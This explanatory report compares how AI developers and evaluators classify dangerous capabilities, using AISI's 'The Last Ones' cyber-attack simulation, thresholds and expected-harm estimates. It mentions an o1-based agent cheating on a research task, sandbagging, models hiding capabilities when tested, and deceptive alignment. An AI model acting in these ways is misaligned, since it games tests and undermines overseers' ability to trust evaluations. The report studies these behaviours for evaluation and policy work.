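# Classifying dangerous AI capabilities and benchmark tasks: competing taxonomies and the choice of an official one

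## What evaluators classify: capabilities, risks, tasks and thresholds

Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes and independent groups that test them, sort the models' capabilities into categories, such as carrying out a cyber attack, helping to make a biological weapon or deceiving the people who run them. Decisions depend on these categories. For example, a company may hold back a model that reaches a certain level in one category, and a regulator may want a report on another. But the organisations have drawn up different lists, and a test that clearly fits one category in one list can fit a different category, or several, in another.

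The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database by scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). By July, the strongest US models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps.

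By subject, the test goes under cyber, and that is where AISI files it.

The Last Ones can also be classified by who acts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides cyber risk into "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, and "autonomy", where AI runs the attack from start to finish. The Last Ones looks like a clear case of autonomy, but its 32 steps also bear on uplift, because a beginner can use an agent that is able to run an attack alone. RAND, a US research organisation, takes this angle in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, noting that such agents are quickly becoming easier to install.

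Classifying by skill would put the test under planning, but the results are ambiguous. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of the run whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long sequence of steps.

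Classifying tasks by harm takes the most argument. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), describes advanced cyber threats partly in terms of attacks on critical infrastructure. The Last Ones, by contrast, simulates an ordinary company network with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. AISI has a separate simulation, "Cooling Tower", for operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure to complete the simulation is poor evidence about its ability to attack infrastructure.

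### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what an AI system can do when testers draw its abilities out fully, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety testing, treats this as the most basic distinction in the field. It gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but does not do so unprompted. Testing the system's coding ability would not show how it behaves unprompted, and the reverse may also be true.

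A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm if no safeguards were in place. To measure it, testers remove obstacles. For The Last Ones, AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models (those whose parameters are kept private by their developers). They also allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its average of 22 steps is closer to a lower bound on its capability than to the maximum, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities generally want to measure.

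Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. Grey and Segerie point out that truthfulness requires both knowledge and honesty, so a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. They also cite an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model that cheated on a research task instead of solving it. The run gave some evidence of a propensity to cheat but didn't show whether the agent could solve the task.

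The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines risks as undesirable outcomes that can harm users, groups or societies and may arise from a model's behaviour or capabilities. Evaluators group these outcomes into risk categories. Test results are less direct evidence of risk than of capability, because the size of a risk also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well the targets defend themselves.

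### How a task becomes evidence

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use "task" to mean a particular specification of a problem, typically one that links inputs to outputs or actions. The Last Ones is a single long task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare AI systems. The ExploitBench benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards exploiting each.

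Tasks are meant to measure a construct, an abstract ability such as reasoning or skill at attacking networks. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they compute a number, called a metric, from what the model did. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators easily confuse the metric with the construct. The Last Ones has at least three metrics. AISI counts steps and completed attacks, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones and scores those. The choice of metric affects how capable a model appears. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, a little over halfway, but finished the attack only once in ten attempts. Whether it is "half as good as an expert" or "usually unsuccessful" depends on how much harm a half-finished break-in does, which none of these metrics measures.

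Getting from a score to a risk category takes a chain of reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lays out. Developers and outside experts first build a threat model: who might cause severe harm, by what route, and where AI would help. They turn it into detailed scenarios and design evaluations to match. Then they interpret the results, using expert judgement as well as the numbers. The Forum describes three common ways of making that last inference:

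- A relative assessment compares a new model with one already tested. If the older model was safe to release and the new one is consistently weaker, the new one is probably safe as well.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific ability whose absence, in the experts' view, is what holds attackers back.
- A threat simulation plays out a large part of the scenario from end to end.

The Last Ones can serve as all three. AISI and CAISI used it for a relative comparison, ranking Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the leading US models. It is a bottleneck assessment if the experts think most attackers fail at stringing steps together, and a threat simulation if they regard the network as a reasonably accurate copy of a real target. The Forum concedes that the line between these last two types is not always precise.

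Success on a task is also stronger evidence than failure. Success shows that a capability exists, at least under the test conditions. From Mythos Preview's success, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside them, but it drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. Grey and Segerie stress that evaluators can confirm a capability but cannot prove its absence. When a model fails, a better prompt or a larger budget might have brought the capability out.

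### Thresholds before and after safeguards

A threshold is a line, fixed in advance, that triggers some action when a model crosses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares four places to draw it:

- Compute thresholds count the computing power that went into training. They are easy to check, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless.
- Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm, as regulators do for aircraft failures. They fit the purpose best, but AI developers lack the failure records to estimate them.
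- Capability thresholds name an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen.
- Outcome-based thresholds start from an intolerable result and ask whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

Safety frameworks are the policies in which developers publish their risk categories, thresholds and responses. The Forum found that these frameworks most often use capability thresholds. It regards capability thresholds as a compromise because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and are easier to measure than risk.

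A capability threshold does not measure how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and many frameworks have a separate threshold for this "residual" risk. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google first tests a model against "critical capability levels", assuming that nothing restrains it. A model reaches the cyber level if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". If a model reaches a level, Google then adds safeguards and judges the residual risk. For capabilities open to misuse, release to outside users depends on that judgement.

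Two models with the same capability can therefore get different verdicts, because one may have stronger safeguards or fewer users. Google also considers what other publicly available models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's own release adds less risk, so the verdict can change even if Google's model doesn't. The Forum warns that this kind of comparison can lead to "risk creep", in which the accepted level of risk rises because everyone measures against the current market. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue.

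None of this wording specifies how many steps of The Last Ones a model must complete to cross Google's cyber level, so someone has to decide. METR, an independent evaluator that compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, rely heavily on benchmark numbers to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can check a numerical cut-off more easily, but it has every weakness of the metric it is based on.

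### Forms of taxonomy

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for deciding what goes in each. The simplest is a flat list, such as the nine dangerous capabilities that Grey and Segerie borrow from Shevlane and colleagues, which include cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and long-horizon planning. The Last Ones fits two of the nine categories equally well.

A hierarchy nests narrower headings inside broader ones. Liu and colleagues' table groups experiments under seven broad risk areas, with each experiment in only one area. This keeps the table tidy, but some of the placements are odd. Their test for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, is under "uncontrolled AI R&D". Many readers would look for it under "deception and scheming", another heading in the table.

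A taxonomy with independent dimensions places every item on each of several scales, and an item's position on one does not determine its position on another. AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks this way, by skill (such as cryptography or reverse engineering) and by difficulty, on four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

The loosest form of classification allows several labels per item, so The Last Ones could have the labels "cyber", "autonomous" and "planning". The labels describe the test well, but anyone who adds up results by label will count the same run three times.

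People usually expect a taxonomy to have categories that do not overlap and leave no gaps, and rules clear enough that two people would sort the same item the same way. Working lists in this field often fall short. Grey and Segerie call their own lists incomplete, and "deception" appears in both their list of capabilities and their list of propensities. How much this matters depends on how the list is used. When CAISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it reported on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The first two overlap, since writing an exploit is a kind of software engineering, but this does little harm to a comparison as long as every model is given the same tasks under the same headings. A gap in a release policy is more serious, because evaluators may never test for a harm that has no category.

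### Lists of risks, capabilities and evaluations

Some disagreements between taxonomies come from comparing lists of different things. A list of risks covers what could go wrong, a list of capabilities covers what a model can do, and a list of evaluation types covers the ways to test for these. Risks and capabilities are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Liu and colleagues call cyber offence, persuasion and self-replication "risk dimensions", while Shevlane's list has close equivalents of all three as capabilities. The relation between risks and capabilities is many-to-many, since planning helps with nearly every kind of attack and one attack may need planning, deception and technical knowledge together. Grey and Segerie add that capabilities can be more dangerous in combination. A model that can deceive and can also tell when it is being tested could hide its capabilities.

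The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy classifies pre-release evaluations by method and objective, rather than by risk or capability. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers to find flaws) and controlled trials with human participants. As for objectives, a maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before safeguards are added, a safeguard evaluation examines what users can still get it to do afterwards, and an uplift study measures how much better people perform with the model than without it. In a biology uplift study, for example, one group might use an AI model and the other only web search, while both attempt steps in synthesizing a pathogen.

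The dimensions are not fully independent, since an uplift study is nearly always a controlled trial. One exercise can also fit more than one category. AISI and CAISI ran The Last Ones mainly to find maximal capability, but they also reported on safeguards, finding that Kimi K3's had not stopped it from attempting the attack.

Grey and Segerie divide the field along three dimensions:

- What evaluators measure. Besides capabilities and propensities, this includes control: whether safety measures still work when the model itself tries to get round them.
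- How they measure it, by observing behaviour or by examining the model's internal workings.
- How the results enter decisions, for instance as a gate that a model must pass before development continues.

The two schemes overlap without matching. The Forum's three objectives have no slot for propensities, which are central for Grey and Segerie.

The term "uplift" shows how mixing different kinds of list can cause confusion. The Forum uses "uplift study" to mean a comparison of people with and without AI. Liu and colleagues use "uplift" for a category of risk, which they measure by having AI agents solve capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They use the agents' results as a proxy for the help that a human attacker would get. Two organisations could therefore both report "low cyber uplift" from quite different experiments.

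### Who evaluates, and for what purpose

Developers test their own models mainly to decide on release and safeguards, so they need only a few categories, each with a threshold and a response attached. They also use the categories when reporting to authorities. Google, for example, aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Such a report is useful only if the reader interprets the categories as the developer did, so clear rules for what belongs in each category matter more in reporting than inside one company.

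Government institutes spend much of their effort comparing models, and the categories they use can change the results. GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier on AISI's short tasks, but only one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones, a longer test. The gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones therefore depends on whether "cyber capability" means isolated skills or a sustained attack. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

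Independent evaluators and benchmark makers also use categories to find gaps in testing, which requires finer headings than a release decision does. A single heading for cyber, for example, would hide two gaps. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, distinguishes in *Introducing SOLVE+* between "atomic" tasks, each a single problem in one main cyber domain, and scenarios that chain many of them. Models now do so well on many of the atomic benchmarks that Irregular wants more scenarios and harder single tasks. RAND identifies the other gap, a shortage of tests with active defenders.

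## The lists of dangerous capabilities in use, compared

Anthropic's safety framework no longer has a cyber category, although the company's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) and automated research. Most other large developers list cyber attacks, and a few list other dangers that Anthropic leaves out.

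METR compared the twelve frameworks that AI developers had published by December 2025. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write one, and four more have since done the same. All twelve developers describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the framework. Eleven deal with the theft of a model's parameters. Nine set capability thresholds, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven intend to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

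Categories therefore have different consequences in different frameworks. If an Amazon model crosses the threshold for one of Amazon's categories, the development team has to add safeguards. NVIDIA's categories have no such thresholds.

METR also recorded which threats each framework covers. With Anthropic's entry brought up to date, the lists compare as follows:

| Developer | Version | Weapons | Cyber attacks | AI research, autonomy and control | Manipulation | Other harms |
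|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | None | None |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, in two categories (non-novel and novel) | None | Automated R&D; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Machine learning R&D; misalignment | Yes | None |
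| Meta | As of December 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI R&D | None | None |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI R&D | None | None |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | CBRN, under "malicious use" | Yes, under "malicious use" | Loss of control | None | None |
| Magic | As of December 2025 | Biological | Yes | AI R&D; autonomous replication | None | None |
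| Naver | As of December 2025 | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | Not named | Loss of control | None | None |
| G42 | As of December 2025 | Biological | Yes | None | None | None |
| Cohere | As of December 2025 | None | Malware | None | None | Child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
| NVIDIA | As of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | None, though autonomy affects how NVIDIA categorises a model's risk | Yes | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

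Google has since issued a 2026 edition of its framework, which keeps the system of critical capability levels. The three "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) date from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

METR names biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research as the most common threats across the frameworks. Of the twelve developers in December 2025, eleven named biological weapons in some form and ten named cyber attacks (eleven if Cohere's entry for malware is counted), but only six named automated AI research.

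### Which risks get onto a list

The lists are short on purpose. Developers have other policies for most of the harm their models might do, and they reserve these frameworks for the worst of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its own members' practice, gives four features of a risk that belongs in a framework:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
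- Severity and scale: many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, with too little warning for anyone to respond.

Each of these leaves room for judgement, severity most of all. The Forum acknowledges that developers share no numerical definition. It mentions the UK's National Risk Register, in which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic's threshold is much higher. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its novel weapons category covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Two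 developers could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree about whether the resulting harm is severe enough to list.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These conditions roughly match the Forum's, except that the Forum does not require a danger to be measurable. OpenAI puts dangers that it does not yet understand well, or cannot yet test for, into a second group called "Research Categories", which includes autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and getting round safety mechanisms.

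There is a good argument for the extra condition, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything. But some capabilities are hard to measure because they interfere with measurement. A model that sandbags could look harmless in all three Tracked Categories, so the results there are only as good as OpenAI's understanding of sandbagging, which it does not formally track.

The Forum also reports that consensus is emerging on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior". The agreement is looser than this suggests, because the Forum found only that each member's framework includes risks from at least two of the three. Meta's, for example, covers weapons and cyber attacks but not the third. Only six members had frameworks to survey, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver fit the pattern less well.

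### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Half of the developers in METR's comparison used the full CBRN heading. OpenAI and Meta covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Magic and G42 covered only biological weapons. METR's comparison lists Anthropic under CBRN, but Anthropic's current policy names only chemical and biological weapons.

Developers may leave out radiological and nuclear weapons because making them requires materials that governments guard closely, so good advice from an AI model removes less of the difficulty. Chemical and biological weapons could also be separated, because pathogens, unlike nerve agents, can spread from person to person. Magic and G42 separate them by listing only biological weapons, but none of the twelve developers gives chemical weapons their own heading.

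Anthropic splits its weapons category by whether the weapon is new. The first category covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use existing chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could let a well-funded team develop a new weapon without having to recruit from the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic plans a wider set of protections for the second category.

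OpenAI and Microsoft make much the same distinction with levels inside a single category. In OpenAI's framework, helping a novice make a known agent counts as "High", and enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one counts as "Critical". A crosswalk (a table that maps one taxonomy onto another) could pair these levels with Anthropic's two categories fairly well, though not exactly. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, and neither of Anthropic's weapons categories has an equivalent.

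So readers cannot infer much about how carefully a developer tests from the number of weapons categories it uses. The breadth of a category matters more when a developer reports results to outsiders. If a company announces that a model is below its CBRN threshold, readers cannot tell from the category whether anyone tested the model on nuclear weapons or only on biology.

### Cyber attacks

Nearly all the lists include cyber attacks, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy has no row for them. METR listed "Cyber Operations" among the threats covered by the company's 2025 policy.

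Anthropic's high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe may explain part of this. An attack on a hospital network or a payment system could be extremely damaging without destabilising global systems. The Forum uses a lower threshold and reaches a different conclusion, reasoning that an AI-assisted attack could hit several critical systems at once and disrupt essential services widely.

Anthropic can still test for cyber capability and restrict it, even though the table in its policy has no row for cyber attacks. The company describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months must cover the threats in the table "at a minimum". But the policy does not require those reports to cover cyber attacks, as it does biological weapons. A reader comparing the developers' frameworks would find a cyber threshold at Amazon and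 none at Anthropic, and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models are less capable of cyber attacks.

Cohere divides these risks differently, listing malware under malicious use and insecure code under harmful outputs. A model that writes insecure code for a well-meaning programmer can do damage even if no attacker is involved at first. The other frameworks' headings for offensive cyber capability would not obviously cover that risk, and a test of hacking skill would not measure it.

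### Manipulation

Of the twelve developers, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have a category for manipulation. Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing report similarly includes persuasion among its main risk dimensions. METR's example of the danger is a malicious campaign to interfere in an election.

OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion, but the company removed the category in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Fortune (2025) reported that several safety and security experts welcomed the clearer categories and the greater attention to autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned about the changes.

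Developers who honestly apply the Forum's four features can disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list. An election decided by manipulation would be hard to reverse, and there is a believable path to that outcome. But propaganda long predates AI, and a model's contribution is hard to separate from that of the people and platforms spreading the material. The harm may also build up over months, which gives others time to respond.

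In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document's contents list has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. OpenAI therefore keeps two lists, one for its own decisions about safeguards and one for explaining its practices to regulators.

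### Autonomy, self-replication, AI research and misalignment

The frameworks differ most in how they classify the risks of AI systems acting with little human direction. Meta and G42 have no category for these risks. xAI and Naver have one broad category, loss of control, and Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy". Amazon lists only automated AI research. Google DeepMind separates machine learning research from misalignment, and Magic separates AI research from autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. Shanghai AI Laboratory has separate categories for uncontrolled AI research, for self-replication, and for deception and scheming.

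The Forum's "advanced autonomous behavior" combines two of these dangers: systems that pursue objectives in conflict with human intentions, and systems that improve themselves rapidly. They can occur together, but they cause harm in different ways. Automated research is dangerous mainly because of its speed. Even a perfectly obedient model could accelerate AI development until developers and governments no longer had time to deal with the other risks. A misaligned model with access to important systems could do serious damage even at the current pace of research.

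Automated research and misalignment also call for different evidence. To assess automated research, evaluators can ask how much of a research team's work a model does and how much faster the team's models improve as a result. To assess misalignment, they need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes both kinds of argument. It says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that remains undetected. The second claim is about propensity, so it fits awkwardly in a list headed "dangerous capabilities".

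Anthropic's policy avoids the awkwardness by heading the column "Capability or usage threshold". Its category for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to act on their own and conceal what they do. A model could therefore enter the category because its developer gave it more access, even if its abilities stayed the same. This makes sense for managing risk, because sabotage requires opportunity, but it complicates comparisons, since the same model could fall inside the category at one company and outside it at another.

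Anthropic's category for automated research is unusual too. In principle it covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. The category also partly measures the company's progress. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause.

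That second route produced a confusing result in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model. No other developer's heading for AI research shows this distinction, so a crosswalk that simply paired Anthropic's category with OpenAI's "AI self-improvement" would lose it.

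Evaluators can use the same category and data and still reach different conclusions. Anthropic supplied extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The lists differ most on self-replication. Magic treats it as a separate threat. OpenAI puts it in its Research Categories, for which tests and understanding are still immature. Anthropic originally set a threshold for it, but in October 2024 changed this to a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing without automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that replication at that level did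 not justify its next tier of protection.

If OpenAI's reason is a lack of better tests, a good benchmark for self-replication could lead it to move the capability onto its main list. A benchmark alone would not change Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic was judging how much harm the capability could do.

### Discrimination and child exploitation

In METR's comparison, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks cover discrimination, and only Cohere's lists child sexual exploitation. METR explains that both companies address risks specific to particular areas of use rather than focusing on catastrophic ones. Cohere's categories follow from that choice, since a business customer that uses a model to screen job applicants has more reason to worry about illegally rejecting someone than about a pandemic.

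Discrimination would usually fail the last condition of the Forum's test. It can affect millions of people, but it tends to build up through many separate decisions, and someone who notices the pattern can correct the system and compensate at least some of the victims. Child exploitation is harder to exclude on those grounds, because the harm to a child can be immediate and permanent. But it falls short on scale, if "scale" means many victims of a single event.

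The Forum also makes a political argument for the narrow list. Countries already broadly recognise the danger of weapons of mass destruction, which international law covers in some cases, whereas views of other AI harms depend more on culture. This helps explain why developers in different countries can agree to include biological weapons. The argument is weaker as a reason for leaving out child sexual exploitation, which is a crime almost everywhere.

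Companies can address harms that their safety frameworks leave out. Anthropic, for example, deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Such policies may lack features found in most safety frameworks, such as thresholds fixed in advance and stated conditions for holding back a release. A longer list would extend those features to more harms, but it would also apply a process designed for rare disasters to everyday problems on which companies have plenty of data.

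### What became of the early lists

Safety frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions and METR published an introduction to the idea. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which had capability thresholds. As more companies published frameworks, the proportion with thresholds fell to nine in twelve.

When Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities in 2024, it used four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about and modify itself and its surroundings). Only cyber-security appears more or less unchanged in the list that METR recorded for the company in December 2025. In that list, harmful manipulation succeeds persuasion, and misalignment is the closest match for self-reasoning and for the deception of developers.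 The list adds CBRN weapons and machine learning research, and no longer has a heading for self-proliferation.

Anthropic's list changed in a similar direction. In an October 2024 update, the company added a threshold for AI research and demoted self-replication. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and has since revised the category for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research in April and July. In November 2026, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said that Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

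## The case for one set of categories with common minimum thresholds

Developers set their own thresholds, word them differently and often test for them with private evaluations. Regulators and other outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, or whether two companies mean the same thing by "high" capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate thresholds also weaken safety, because a company with a lax threshold can release models sooner while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to match it. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds in three categories: cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

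Developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. The evidence for a race is weaker. Anterola and colleagues call the race "potential", and they give no case in which one company's weak threshold led another to lower its own. Their best example shows only that two companies' policies differed. In April 2026, OpenAI's cyber threshold triggered extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, which had done better on The Last Ones.

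Supporters use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Any company may still set a stricter threshold. Shared measurement matters because developers can agree on wording and still make different decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the frameworks of the Forum's members already contain nearly the same biological threshold, which is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. But the members have not agreed on what counts as "significant", so each developer uses its own judgement.

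### Expected harm as a common unit

Some thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe the harm that might follow. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm, the average harm expected per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had already recommended this measure for misuse. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines it in much the same way.

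The calculation starts with a single kind of attack, or "pathway":

**expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

The analyst calculates the harm in a world without AI and in a world with it, then subtracts the first result from the second to get the harm that AI adds. Finally, the analyst multiplies this difference by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API (a connection to a model running on the company's own servers) counts as 1, and tighter access scores lower. Open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, score higher because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

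One of the paper's ten cyber pathways is ransomware attacks on large companies. Without AI, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

A model as capable as Mythos Preview is then assumed to add 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from The Last Ones. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but Anterola and colleagues use a later evaluation in which it finished 6 of 10. Applying their release multipliers to the $12 billion gives:

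| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $24 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $12 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| API for vetted users only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 |

All these inputs are illustrative "author-calibrated priors", meaning the authors' own starting assumptions. The $12 billion covers only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

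Across all ten pathways, the paper estimates that public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion to a baseline of $500 billion of cybercrime a year. Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from high-volume crime that takes little skill, such as phishing and email fraud. The paper uses $1 billion, a figure from a California law, as a reference for judging whether the total is acceptable. To get below that, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

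### A provisional threshold for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyber based on task completion rather than dollars. A model would trigger extra safeguards if its rate of finishing The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, given a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed software set-up and a number of attempts announced in advance.

They chose The Last Ones because it did best on three criteria for a good indicator: models have not yet reached the top score, other groups have validated it, and it bears directly on the risk. Cybench, a better-known set of hacking puzzles, fails the first criterion because the best models already score about 93%. No model released before 2026 had finished The Last Ones, so they regard a first completion as a real change in what models can do. They also think a yes-or-no line is easier to defend than a cut-off such as 5%.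 Such a line may also be harder to loosen gradually. METR's policy director, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), warned that abandoning "binary thresholds" could enable a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk escalates little by little.

Under the rule, a model crosses the line only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the verdict, but a single completion is still enough to cross the line. With the specified Clopper–Pearson interval, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Kimi K3, which finished once in ten attempts, would therefore cross the line. Requiring two or three completions would come closer to the rule's purpose.

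The result is provisional for other reasons as well. The paper sets only the lowest threshold, with higher ones planned for models that find vulnerabilities on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets. The Last Ones simulation has no defenders, and when the paper came out in July 2026, the strongest US models were already completing nearly 90% of its steps on average. An outside evaluator can run the simulation to check the capability half of the threshold, but cannot currently check the safeguard half, because that requires seeing how often a company's identity checks fail and how many banned users get back in.

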